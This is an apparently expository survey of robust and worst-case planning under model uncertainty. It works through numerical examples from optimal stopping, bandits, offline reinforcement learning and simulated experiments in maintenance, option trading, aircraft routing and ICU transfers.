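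Published cliff examples mostly use uncertainty sets in which staying away from the edge helps. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023), the agent may slip onto a neighbouring square with uncertain probability. The nominal planner walks beside the cliff, while the robust one keeps away. *ACReL* (2021) trains an agent in a grid with lava against an adversary with a limited budget, and the agent also learns a safer path than the shortest one.

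Designers of adversarial training make the same choice when they decide what the adversary can do. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes versions in which the adversary can push the simulated body, add noise to the agent's actions, or occasionally take control. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the adversary can alter each component of an action by at most $\epsilon$. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, also allow for random failures instead of a hostile attacker. Their agent can learn to cope with attacks or failures it has never experienced, but only because the designer has specified what might happen and how often.

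Tessler and colleagues see it as a major advantage that the designer only has to choose $\alpha$, though they acknowledge that their method can't cover every kind of disturbance. A simulated one-legged hopper whose mass differed from training did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. In most of their simulated tasks, the robust agents did better than the ordinary one even without disturbances. But on a pole-balancing task, the version with random takeovers did worse, perhaps because the adversary was strong enough to stop the agent from learning the task.

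Tests on a four-legged robot also suggest that no single level of caution protects against every change in conditions. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compares five policies trained with CVaR and one ordinary policy in eight altered environments. With drifting sensor noise or delayed commands, the most cautious policy scored nearly twice as high as the ordinary one. But neither was best in all eight environments.

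### Planning for the best case

An optimistic planner ranks each policy by its expected reward under the most favorable model in the set. In the running example, it values the gamble at 65 and so prefers it to a sure 60, even though the gamble averages only 50 under the best estimate. Its switch point mirrors the robust planner's. It moves from the sure 60 to the gamble once the allowed error exceeds (60 − 50)/100 = 0.10.

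This risk-seeking comes from model uncertainty. If the planner knew that the chance was one half, it would take the guaranteed 60. A planner with a sufficiently negative risk coefficient would gamble even knowing the chance. After 400 plays, the gamble's best-case value falls to 55, and the optimistic planner takes the 60 too.

An optimist values the gamble and the opposite bet at 65 each, but a fair coin toss between them at only 50, so it picks one bet rather than hedging. Grand-Clément's notes explain that, with a rectangular set, an optimistic problem is an ordinary MDP with extra actions, as if the planner chose both the move and the model. At least one optimal policy therefore never randomises. Researchers were studying optimistic and pessimistic evaluation together by 1997, and optimism later became a standard way to make learning agents explore.

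Worst-case planning is also one of the few ways of handling model uncertainty that a planner can apply one step at a time, using a Bellman equation. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) put a probability distribution over the models and apply a risk measure to the resulting expected returns. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a Bellman equation exists only if the planner uses the worst model, the best model or the plain average. A compromise such as averaging over the worst half of the models needs another method, for instance one that adds information to the state.

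In the experiments in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022), agents trained with extra weight on bad outcomes consistently did better than agents trained with extra weight on good ones. The paper's explanation is that the optimistic agents kept improving what already went well and neglected the rest. This is only indirect evidence about best-case planning, because these agents were optimistic about outcomes rather than models.

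A planner can use optimism to break ties without weakening its worst-case guarantee. Suppose the sure option is worth exactly 35. It then ties with the gamble in the worst case, so a robust planner could take either. But the gamble is worth at least 35 in every model and as much as 65 in the best one, so there is no reason to refuse it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* generalizes this into a method that finds the policies with the best worst case, then chooses among them by their best case. If only one policy remains, no other policy does at least as well in every model and better in some.

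## What if the planner can wait, or learn about the gamble?

In most of the examples so far, turning down the sure reward meant taking the gamble, but often a planner can also wait for something better. Suppose it can take 40 now or wait for a later offer, which is equally likely to be 20 or 60. If the offer is 20, the planner can refuse it and fall back on 30. Waiting is worth 45 on average (half of 60 plus half of 30), so an ordinary planner waits.

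More risk makes waiting more attractive. If the later offer will be 0 or 80, it still averages 40, but waiting is now worth 55. The planner gains when the good offer is higher but doesn't lose when the bad offer is lower, because it can take the fallback instead.

More ambiguity makes waiting less attractive. In the earlier example with offers of 20 and 60, the chance of getting the 60 might be as low as 0.2. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 in the worst case, so a robust planner takes the 40. The error has to be quite large for this to happen, because the fallback narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes to 30. With the running example's error of 0.15, waiting would still be worth 40.5 in the worst case.

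### Job offers and parking spaces

Economists call this kind of choice an optimal stopping problem, and job search is a standard example. An unemployed worker gets one wage offer per period and either accepts it for good or collects a benefit and waits for the next. The best rule is to accept anything at or above some reservation wage. Nishimura and Ozaki (2001), in *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, showed that a riskier spread of wages raises the reservation wage, while more ambiguity about the spread lowers it. ("Knightian uncertainty" is another name for ambiguity, after the economist Frank Knight.)

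Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki (2023), in *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited*, give a version that is easy to calculate. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $a$ and $b$, the benefit is $c$, and the discount factor is $\gamma$. With chance $\varepsilon$, an offer may come from some other distribution, as in the contamination sets described earlier. For a worker who plans for the worst, the reservation wage $R$ solves

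$$R = c + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(b-R)^2}{2(b-a)}.$$

With a benefit of 20 and a discount factor of 0.9, the worker's reservation wage is about 58 if offers range from 20 to 80 and the worker trusts that distribution. Widening the range to between 0 and 100 raises it to about 67. If 30% of offers might then come from some other distribution ($\varepsilon = 0.3$), it falls to 63, because in the worst model all of those offers are too low to accept. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the reservation wage falls towards 20, and the worker takes any job that pays more than the benefit.

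This result holds only if the worker is pessimistic enough. Kishishita and colleagues also study workers who put some weight on the best model and the rest on the worst. In the example with offers from 0 to 100, ambiguity starts to *raise* the reservation wage once the weight on the best model exceeds about 0.16. If the discount factor is 0.99, a weight of 0.06 is enough. A patient worker already refuses nearly every offer, so there are few acceptable offers to lose under the worst model, but there can be more offers at the very top under the best model.

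People seem to behave more like the pessimist. In a laboratory search task, subjects searched for less time and settled for less when they didn't know the distribution of points on offer (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2011, *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty*). Similarly, Izhakian and Yermack report in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options* that volatility leads executives to hold their options longer, while ambiguity leads them to exercise them earlier.

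*Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007) gives a general theory of such problems and applies it to parking. A driver heading for a ferry wants to park as close as possible to the dock but can't see which spaces ahead are free. If one space in twenty is free, the best plan is to start looking 13 spaces before the dock and take the first free one. If the proportion could be as low as one in a hundred, a robust driver starts looking 68 spaces away.

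The driver plans as if the lowest chance were known to be the true one. Similarly, Riedel proves that in every stopping problem with a rectangular set, there is a single worst model under which an ordinary planner would choose the same stopping rule as the robust planner. That model can change with the payments.

The theorem can fail without rectangularity. In one of Riedel's examples, a price moves up or down twice, and the chance of an upward move is the same both times, either 1/3 or 2/3. The planner gets 6 at the end if the two moves go in opposite directions and nothing otherwise. It can instead stop after one move and get 3 if the price went up or 1 if it went down. Waiting until the end is worth 2.67 on average under either model, but working backwards gives a value of only 2.33. A planner that works backwards would therefore accept a sure 2.5 at the start, even though waiting has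 a higher worst-case average. As in the two-day job, this happens because working backwards combines two models that can't both be true.

### When stopping is the ambiguous choice

In all of these cases, stopping ends the ambiguity. The worker knows the wage and the driver can see the space. But an investor who stops waiting and builds a factory still faces ambiguity, because the uncertain profits are yet to come.

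*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) studies a firm that owns a patent and must decide when to build a factory. Suppose the factory costs 100, would earn 40 this year, and would earn 150 next year in a boom or 30 in a slump. There is no discounting. The firm can build now, or wait and build next year only if there is a boom.

| What the firm knows | Build now | Wait | Choice |
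|---|---|---|---|
| Boom has an even chance | 30 | 25 | build |
| Same chance, but profits of 170 or 10 | 30 | 35 | wait |
| Chance of a boom may be as low as 0.35 | 12 | 17.5 | wait |

More risk and more ambiguity both make the firm wait, but for different reasons. Risk makes waiting more valuable, while ambiguity lowers the value of both choices and lowers the value of building the most. A firm that builds now is exposed to the whole gap of 120 between boom and slump, whereas a firm that waits gets either 50 or nothing. An error of 0.15 therefore lowers the value of building by 18 and the value of waiting by 7.5. The patent becomes more valuable with risk (35 instead of 30) and less valuable with ambiguity (17.5). Nishimura and Ozaki find the same pattern in a continuous-time model where the average growth rate of profits is uncertain.

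Ambiguity therefore shortens the job search and delays the investment. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, reconcile the two results by showing that ambiguity always lowers the value of being able to wait, but whether the planner stops sooner depends on how much it also lowers the value of stopping.

In one of their examples, uncertainty about the odds leads the investor to invest sooner. A project costs 145 and has just risen in value to 150, and next period it will be worth 225 or 75. The investor can make 5 now or wait for a possible gain of 80, but values money received next period at only a fifth as much. If the chance of a rise is one half, waiting is worth 8, so the investor waits. If the chance could be as low as one quarter, worst-case evaluation puts the value of waiting at 4, so the investor takes the 5. Investing yields the project's current value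 immediately, so the investor faces no uncertainty afterwards.

If the project instead pays uncertain profits for years, their formula gives the opposite result. Suppose the project costs 500, each year's profit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the discount factor is 0.9. An investor who trusts these odds waits to invest until a year's profit is at least 76. If 5% of future profits might come from some other distribution, the investor waits until it is at least 84.

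The same reasoning applies to closing a firm. Ambiguity about the market makes an owner close sooner if the firm's assets have a known price, but ambiguity about the price of the assets makes the owner keep the firm open longer. As with the doubtful promise of 40 in the previous section, worst-case planning favours the less ambiguous reward, which may come from either stopping or waiting.

### Learning before a single choice

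Waiting can also bring information. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2017) adds this possibility to Ellsberg's urns. Before betting on either urn, the planner can pay to watch a noisy signal about the mix in urn B. The planner believes that red makes up either 3/8 or 5/8 of urn B, and assigns a range of probabilities to each.

In Epstein and Ji's numerical example, a winning bet pays 1 and watching costs 0.01 per unit of time. If the probability that urn B is mostly red could be anything from 0.475 to 0.525, the planner bets on urn A without watching. If the range is 0.48 to 0.52, it watches for about 0.61 units of time on average when the balls are evenly split, almost exactly as long as a planner with no ambiguity would. Epstein and Ji prove that more ambiguity makes the planner watch longer, up to a cutoff beyond which it doesn't watch at all. In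 this example, ambiguity has almost no effect until it reaches that cutoff.

The chance to learn doesn't always remove ambiguity, because the planner may refuse the signal after evaluating it under its worst model too. Whenever the evidence points towards red, the worst model is the one with the most weight on a mostly blue urn. Under that model, the planner expects further evidence to be less decisive, so learning looks slow and only a long and expensive look seems worthwhile. In a related result, a planner testing two hypotheses may stop collecting data even when an ordinary planner with any single prior from its set would continue.

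Epstein and Ji also find that a planner that starts watching never ends up betting on urn A, though this probably depends on the set-up. The planner has ruled out an even mix in urn B, so it treats evidence that favours neither colour as noise and is in the same position as when it chose to start watching. Epstein and Ji expect the result to change if the planner thinks an even mix is possible.

They use a rectangular set, which keeps the planner's later choices consistent with its original plan. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, drop that requirement. In one of their examples, the head of a biotech company looks for proof that a drug works. Proof can arrive only if the drug works, so a long search without success suggests that it doesn't.

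Early on, the worst case is that the drug is useless and the search wastes money. Later, when the company is about to give up, the worst case is that the drug works. The company therefore keeps searching long after an ordinary planner would have stopped. If its head foresees this, stopping early may look better than getting trapped in an endless search. Auster and colleagues show that the best response can be to stop at a random time, which hedges against both a wasted search and a missed drug. When ambiguity is high enough, the expected search is longer for drugs that are unlikely to work, although the company should search longer for the more promising ones.

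Epstein and Ji offer their paper as advice, and see no reason to recommend a rule that forces planners to work around their own future choices. Auster and colleagues want to explain why real decision-makers can be both indecisive and hasty. Epstein and Ji's aim is more relevant to a designer choosing how an artificial planner should reason.

### Learning by trying

Often the only way to learn about a gamble is to take it. Suppose the planner chooses ten times between the sure 40 and the gamble, whose chance of winning is fixed at either 0.35 or 0.65.

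| Plan for ten rounds | Total if the chance is 0.35 | Total if the chance is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Gamble once, then take the 40 | 395 | 425 |
| Gamble once, and keep gambling only after a first win | 379 | 571 |
| Always gamble | 350 | 650 |

A strict worst-case planner always takes the 40, since every other plan has a worst-case total below 400. The third plan would earn 21 less in the bad model and 171 more in the good one, but the maxmin rule doesn't count that gain. More rounds wouldn't help, because in the model where the chance is 0.35, the gamble is never worth taking, so there is nothing useful to learn from it.

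This makes the caution permanent. In the earlier example, a planner with 43 recorded plays of the gamble took the guaranteed 40, and one with 400 gambled. A planner that has to make those plays itself never gets from 43 to 400, because it keeps taking the guaranteed 40.

A Bayesian planner instead puts probabilities on the models and updates them as results come in. If it starts with equal probabilities on the two models, it values the gamble at 50 and takes it. It still takes the gamble after one loss, because its estimated chance of winning is then 0.455, above the break-even 0.4.

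Optimistic planners also try the gamble. A common method in machine learning ranks each action by the top of its confidence interval, so an action can rank highly because it has done well or because the planner knows little about it. If the true chance is 0.35, a simple version with 95% intervals would need roughly 350 plays before the top of the interval fell below 0.4, and each play would earn 5 less on average than the safe option. The total loss would be large, but it would stop growing once the planner switched to the safe option. If the true chance is 0.65, a pessimist who never tries the gamble loses an average of 25 per round for ever.

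Worst-case planning doesn't always rule out learning, however. Suppose that one of two machines pays 100 every round and the other never pays, and the planner doesn't know which is which. Trying either machine costs at most one round. After that the planner knows which machine pays, so its ten-round total is at least 900. It tries a machine because learning is useful in both models. (If the set let Nature swap the machines every round, one round would reveal nothing about the next.)

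The planner may also consider a range of beliefs about the models, as in Epstein and Ji's work, instead of allowing for each model to be certain. Suppose every belief in the range gives the good model a probability of at least 0.15. The third plan in the table is then worth at least 0.85 × 379 + 0.15 × 571, or about 408, so the planner tries the gamble instead of taking the sure 400. With this plan, a minimum probability of about 0.11 is enough. The refusal to explore therefore comes from allowing for beliefs in which the bad model is certain or nearly certain.

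### Bandits with unknown odds

Researchers call repeated choices like this bandit problems, after the old name for slot machines, and call each option an "arm". In a standard bandit problem with one uncertain arm and one fixed payment, the uncertain arm's index is the fixed payment per round that the planner would find equally attractive. The index is usually higher than the arm's average reward, because trying the arm also provides information. *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) shows that such an index still exists under worst-case evaluation. A planner has less reason to try an arm if that arm is more ambiguous, and more reason if the other arms are more ambiguous.

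*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) studies a choice between an ambiguous arm and a familiar one. Instead of limiting the possible models to a fixed set, it penalizes models that are far from the nominal one. The planner tries the ambiguous arm only if its belief in that arm is above a threshold, which rises with the planner's aversion to ambiguity. Giving the planner a separate, unambiguous source of information about the arm raises the threshold further, presumably because the planner then has less reason to learn by trying the arm itself.

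Anderson (2012) found that ambiguity-averse agents appear to undervalue experimenting, even though they would pay more than others to learn an arm's true average. One round of the running example shows how a planner might refuse the gamble yet pay more to learn the true chance of winning. Suppose that chance is either 0.35 or 0.65, and the probability that it is 0.65 lies somewhere between 0.15 and 0.85. In the worst case the gamble is worth 39.5, so the planner takes the guaranteed 40. If it knew the true chance before choosing, it would gamble only when the chance was 0.65. Choosing this way would be worth at least 0.15 × 65 + 0.85 × 40 = 43.75, so the planner would pay up to 3.75 for the information. An ordinary planner that considered both chances equally likely would pay only 2.5.

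For a cautious planner, a good source of outside information may be worth more than permission to experiment. But the strictest planner, which takes seriously the possibility that the bad model is certain, would place no value on the information, because in that model the information wouldn't change its choice.

### Pessimism on purpose

The objection that pessimism prevents learning is much weaker in offline reinforcement learning, because a program that has only past data couldn't experiment anyway. Optimism is also more dangerous than usual, since the program can't test an action it overrates, so it discovers the mistake only after deployment.

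*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) is an influential pessimistic method. It trains several models of the environment on the same data and treats a state and action as unknown if the models' predictions disagree strongly. In its planning model, an unknown action leads to a state with a very low reward and no exit, so the program learns to stay where the data is good.

A policy's score in this pessimistic model is, up to an error term, a lower bound on its score in the real environment. How much worse the program does than the best policy depends on how soon that policy would enter the unknown region. Pessimism reduces performance only slightly if the data covers the best policy well, but if the data comes from poor decisions, the program may never try actions outside that data.

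For that reason, some researchers now question whether offline learning needs explicit pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* instead uses a distribution over plausible models to train an agent that can adapt once it sees how the real environment responds. This restores some of the value of exploring, since the agent can plan to learn after deployment. The approach suits a game or a warehouse better than a setting where the first mistake could be fatal.

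Pessimism can also guard against mistakes in the reward. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't account for it. The robot treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than taking it literally. It assumes only that the reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. Since that environment had no lava, many values for lava fit the evidence equally well.

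The robot then plans for a bad case among the rewards that fit. Suppose reaching the target is worth 100, each step on dirt costs 1, and a step on lava could be worth anything from −20 to 20. A direct route with two steps of dirt and two of lava is worth 58 in the worst case, while a ten-step route on dirt is worth 90, so the robot takes the dirt route. It would also do this if the unfamiliar lava were valuable, because it can't tell an unforeseen danger from an unforeseen opportunity.

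The pessimistic agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* gets new information from a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy that the designers consider safe. The agent plans for the worst of its more probable world-models, but at each step it may let the mentor act instead, and it learns from what happens.

Cohen and Hutter prove two main guarantees. In the long run, the agent performs at least about as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is also very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if the designers couldn't have specified it in advance. The proofs assume that the agent's models include the true one. For the second guarantee, they must also include models in which the unprecedented event turns out badly. The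 agent is a mathematical ideal that would need far more computing power than any real machine has.

The usual objection is that an agent this cautious may do very little. The mentor partly addresses this. In the running example, a mentor who sometimes gambles could provide the evidence that the agent would never gather itself, and after enough successes the agent would gamble too. But if the mentor always takes the 40, the agent may do the same forever and still satisfy both guarantees.

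## What does the caution gain and cost in experiments?

Researchers have compared the performance of cautious and ordinary planners in simulations. Most of the experiments with an identifiable sure option date from the early 2000s to 2020. None of them let a planner control a real aircraft, hospital or portfolio.

The robust policy has the best worst case of all policies, so it can't do worse than the nominal policy when each is tested on its own worst model in the set. Likewise, the nominal policy can't do worse than the robust one when both are tested on the nominal model. Both results follow from the mathematics, but experiments can show how large the differences are. They can also test whether caution helps against errors outside the set, which the planner didn't allow for.

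### Replacing a worn machine

*The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2006) measured both differences on a machine that gradually wears out. In each period, the planner can replace the machine for a known price or keep it running and risk further wear. Running costs and the uncertainty about them both rise with wear. With $n$ levels of wear, the true cost at level $h$ may differ from the estimate by up to $2h/n$ in either direction. Replacement is therefore the sure option, although the new machine will also wear out.

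The total costs at the two ends of their trade-off were as follows.

| Policy | Cost on the best estimate | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Robust | 18.76 | 25.68 |

The robust planner's cost is about 12% (1.97) higher under the best estimate and about 12% (3.60) lower in the worst case. This is a better trade than in the running example, where the planner gives up 10 to gain 5. If either the best estimate or the worst case must be true, the robust policy has a lower average cost once the probability of the worst case exceeds 35%, compared with two thirds in the running example.

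Xu and Mannor's method also finds the best compromises between these two policies. Because the planner can mix policies, each equal increase in the estimated cost reduces the worst-case cost by no more than the one before. If a planner insists on the lowest possible worst-case cost, the last reductions therefore add the most estimated cost per unit.

They also simulated each policy 300 times, drawing the running costs uniformly at random from their ranges. The best estimate of each cost then equals the average of its draws in expectation, so the policies close to the nominal one had the lowest average costs. The more cautious policies did better on a measure that gives extra weight to the most expensive runs. But if the simulation draws each cost separately, it will almost never come near the worst case of 29.28, which requires every running cost to be at the top of its range.

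Machine replacement is still a test case for robust planning. Shahri Majarshin (2025) studies it in *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance*, using an uncertainty set based on data and a random model of wear.

### Cashing in an option

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until some date. If the fixed price is 100 and the share now trades at 60, using the option pays 40 at once. Waiting may pay more if the share falls further, or nothing if it recovers. This is much like the running example, except that the owner can reconsider each time the price changes.

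In *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014) simulated a share whose price rises by a fixed factor with probability $p$ and otherwise falls by another fixed factor. The planner estimated $p$ from past prices. The nominal version used the estimate itself, while the robust version allowed for any value in its 95% confidence interval. Both then traded on new prices from the same process.

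As in the job search, only waiting is ambiguous, so the robust planner tends to cash in sooner. In 100 repetitions, it was less likely than the nominal planner to end up with little or nothing, but less likely to get a high payoff. An earlier version of the work, *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013), reports 200 repetitions with varying amounts of data and confidence levels. The robust policy again did better in the low percentiles and worse in the high ones, and the effect grew with the uncertainty.

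These results are about risk more than ambiguity, because the experiments measured the spread of payoffs under the true $p$. The planner's payoffs varied less because it collected its reward sooner, and a planner that knew $p$ and disliked risk would have done the same. The true $p$ also lay inside the planner's interval about 95% of the time.

In a second test, the trader also held a call option, which pays if the price rises above a certain level, so the trader could profit from a large move in either direction. The robust policy had a significantly smaller chance of losing the whole investment. Its uncertainty set was rectangular, so $p$ could vary with the price. In the worst case, the share tends to rise when its price is low and fall when its price is high, which keeps the price near the middle, where neither option pays. The planner was guarding against this pattern, which couldn't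 happen in the simulation because it used a single fixed $p$.

### Flying round a storm

In a simulated flight from the early 2000s, the sure option performed worst. *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty* (Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong) studied a 45-minute trip with a possible storm across the middle of the route. The usual practice at the time was to treat the storm zone as closed and fly around it. This detour took 51.5% longer than the direct route, about 23 extra minutes, whether or not the storm was there.

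The aircraft could instead fly towards the zone and decide later. It received a weather update every 15 minutes and had definite information on whether there was a storm in any area within 15 minutes' flight. If there was a storm in the zone, the aircraft could still turn aside, but turning late made the trip longer.

The planner's best estimates, each based on 100 observations, were a 0.80 chance that an existing storm would last another 15 minutes and a 0.25 chance that a storm would appear in a clear zone. If the estimates were exactly right, the nominal policy's delay averaged 8%, or less than 4 minutes. With errors in the estimates, its delay was at least 25%, or about 11 minutes. Nilim and colleagues report "almost 10%" less delay for the robust policy. They probably mean percentage points, which would make its delay about 15%, or 7 minutes.

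The robust planner could turn aside later, which limits the damage from a bad model, so it didn't choose the sure detour. A large enough uncertainty set would include models where the storm is certain to be there, and the planner would then take the detour from the start. Ordinary planning accounts for most of the improvement over the old practice, cutting the delay from 51.5% to about 25% even when the estimates are wrong. Robust planning cuts it by roughly another 10 points.

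The uncertainty set contained every pair of chances that made the past observations likely enough. With 100 observations of each kind, a 95% set would let the chance of a storm lasting rise to about 0.885 and the chance of one appearing to about 0.36. Nilim and colleagues plot the delays for many sizes of set, most of them much larger than this, and don't say which size gives the delays of 25% and 15%. The case for robustness would be weaker if those delays occur only with errors in the estimated chances that the data practically rules out.

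The method also makes the worst case somewhat too severe. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui explain that they build the set as if the probabilities were fixed but let them change at every step, because planning for the worst fixed probabilities seems to be hard. They chose likelihood-based sets partly because a separate interval for each probability can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and make the planner very conservative.

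Real forecasts at the time were much worse than the estimates in the simulation, detecting only 28% of storms and having a false-alarm rate of 0.75. Nilim and colleagues give these figures as a reason for their work, but they didn't test their policies on those forecasts.

### Moving patients to intensive care

Doctors can move a patient to intensive care early, or wait and risk an emergency. *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) models this choice with data from 174,632 stays at 21 California hospitals. Each patient on an ordinary ward has a severity score from 1 to 10, which the model updates every six hours.

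An early transfer only loosely resembles a fixed reward, but its outcome is very predictable in the model. Patients transferred early die with probability 0.0009, compared with 0.4761 for those who deteriorate suddenly on the ward. On the model's reward scale, recovering on the ward is worth 5,000, an early transfer about 3,800, and a sudden deterioration about 1,870 on average. The uncertainty set covers only changes in patients' condition on the ward, so the value of an early transfer is the same in every model in the set.

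Because the dataset was large, the allowed error in each probability was small. The basic margin was between roughly 0.0001 and 0.001, with twice as much room upwards as downwards. Even so, the nominal planner moved patients with a score of 6 or more, while the robust planner moved those with a score of 5 or more. In a simulated hospital, the nominal rule moves 10.2% of patients and the robust rule moves 27.1%. A small uncertainty in the probabilities can therefore have a large practical effect if many patients have the score on which the two rules differ. Grand-Clément and colleagues warn that these cut-offs depend heavily on the rewards, which they had to choose themselves.

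They then tested each possible cut-off in the simulated hospital. With 20 models drawn at random from the confidence intervals, the death rate differed from its nominal value by 3.84% on average and 8.82% at most. (All changes here are relative, so a 10% rise would take a death rate from 5% to 5.5%.) The worst-case models raised the death rate by 18% to 23% with the smallest of three uncertainty sets, and by 40% to 50% with the other two.

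So a hospital that checked its policy against random errors might think it was much safer than a worst-case analysis would suggest. But the worst-case figures are not therefore a good forecast, because the worst case in the rectangular set lowers the chance of recovery at every severity score and raises every chance of death at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider this unlikely and prefer factor sets, here based on shared medical causes. They also argue that worst-case values inside the confidence intervals are as likely as the best estimates, but this is too strong, because values near the edge of an interval fit the data less well than those near the centre.

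These increases affect every cut-off, and the robust policy doesn't prevent them. It moves more patients early, which generally lowers the death rate but makes the intensive care unit fuller.

Caution about patients' health favours moving more of them, but a limit on how full the unit can be may reverse that choice. Suppose the hospital wants the unit to be no more than 72% full on average. On the best estimate, moving patients with a score of 5 or more meets this limit and leads to fewer deaths than waiting for a score of 6. But in the worst case from the smallest set, the unit would be 74.0% full. A planner that must keep to the limit even then would wait for a score of 6, which keeps the unit 71.9% full in its own worst case.

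### Testing outside the set

Most of these tests stayed largely within the models that the planner had already considered, so their results depend heavily on how the researcher picks the test model. In the running example, a researcher might draw the true chance of winning evenly from 0.35 to 0.65. The gamble would then have the higher average in five out of six draws, and taking the 40 would look foolish. Another researcher might always test at 0.35, which would make taking the 40 look wise. Neither test shows whether 0.35 to 0.65 was a sensible range. That matters in practice because a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected, as Delage and Mannor (2010) point out in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*.

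Chow and colleagues did test outside the uncertainty set, by planning routes across a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1, hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the trip, and 5% of the time the vehicle moves in a random direction. One planner minimised the average cost, and the other minimised CVaR at 0.11, the average cost of the highest-cost 11% of trips. This is risk aversion rather than worst-model planning, and there is no fixed reward, but the cautious route has less variable results.

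Both planners worked from the same map. Chow and colleagues then made 20 test maps by giving each obstacle a one-half chance of moving to a neighbouring square, and ran each policy 20 times on every map. The table's last column is a rough estimate that assumes every collision came after 25 moves.

| Planner | Failed runs out of 400 | Average cost of successful runs | Estimated average cost of all runs |
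|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | more than 120 | 18.137 | 20.4 |
| CVaR at 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 | 19.0 |

When both planners succeed, the cautious route is about a fifth longer, although its discounted cost is only 4% higher. The planners discount later costs by a factor of 0.95 per move, so even an endless trip would cost only 20. The 4% difference therefore corresponds to roughly ten extra moves.

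On the original map, the cautious planner couldn't have had a lower average cost than the planner that minimised average cost. On the altered maps, it probably did once collisions are counted, so caution was worthwhile here even without giving the worst cases extra weight.

This test used errors that the cautious planner hadn't considered. CVaR at 0.11 is equivalent to allowing the probability of any course of events to rise to about nine times its nominal value. But an obstacle that moves onto the route can turn an impossible collision into a nearly certain one, and multiplying zero by nine still gives zero. The planner had kept its distance from obstacles because of the random moves, and the same distance happened to protect it when the map was wrong. It would have helped much less if the error had been, say, a small chance of engine failure on every move, which counts against a longer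 route, as with the way round the river. (The planner used the algorithm that Hau and colleagues later proved can choose the wrong policy. That casts doubt on whether its route was the best one for CVaR, but not on the number of failed runs.)

In Tamar and colleagues' third test of option trading, the model also had the wrong form. The true chance of a price rise differed above and below a certain price, but both planners estimated a single chance from the data. This time, the robust policy did better across the whole range of payoffs, not just at the low end, giving the trader at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff as the other planner's policy did.

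A likely reason is that the robust planner's rectangular set already allowed the chance to vary with the price. That variation was impossible in the earlier test with two options, so guarding against it was unnecessary, but it did occur in this test. If both true chances also lay within the planner's interval, its uncertainty set contained the true model, and the test departed less from the robust planner's assumptions than from the nominal planner's.

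Another way to test an agent outside its training model is to change a physical property of the simulated machine. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, then tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent trained to maximise average reward did significantly worse when the length changed, and they give this as a reason for risk-sensitive training. But the task has no sure option, so the experiment can't show whether risk-sensitive training would make an agent prefer one.

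None of these experiments replayed the policies on real events that the planner hadn't seen. That would be fairly easy for storms, because an aircraft's route doesn't affect the weather. A researcher could estimate the probabilities from one year's records and then work out how late the aircraft would have arrived under each policy the next year. Past share prices would work similarly for a small trader. Hospital records are harder to use, because they show what happened to a patient who stayed on the ward but not what would have happened if doctors had moved that patient early.

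## Can a planner be less cautious without ignoring model error?

A worst-case planner takes the sure 40 because the chance of winning the gamble might be as low as 0.35. More data, or better use of the same data, can raise that lower limit and make the planner less cautious. Alternatively, the planner can keep the range of 0.35 to 0.65 but use a rule that also considers chances above 0.35.

### Choosing the size of the set

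Hoeffding's inequality is a common way to turn data into an uncertainty set. It guarantees that after $n$ plays, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed success rate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true chance. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the margin falls to 0.10 after about 185 plays. If half of those plays succeeded, the running example has reached its switch point, and the planner returns to the gamble.

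Hoeffding's margin is wide because it holds for any true chance and any number of plays. The approximate intervals in the earlier examples reach a margin of 0.10 after about 97 plays. Both methods also guard against errors in both directions, although the worst-case guarantee still holds if the gamble turns out better than estimated. A planner that allots the whole 5% chance of error to the lower bound needs fewer plays.

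| Method, with half the plays successful | Plays before the planner gambles |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, errors in both directions | 185 |
| Hoeffding, low side only | 150 |
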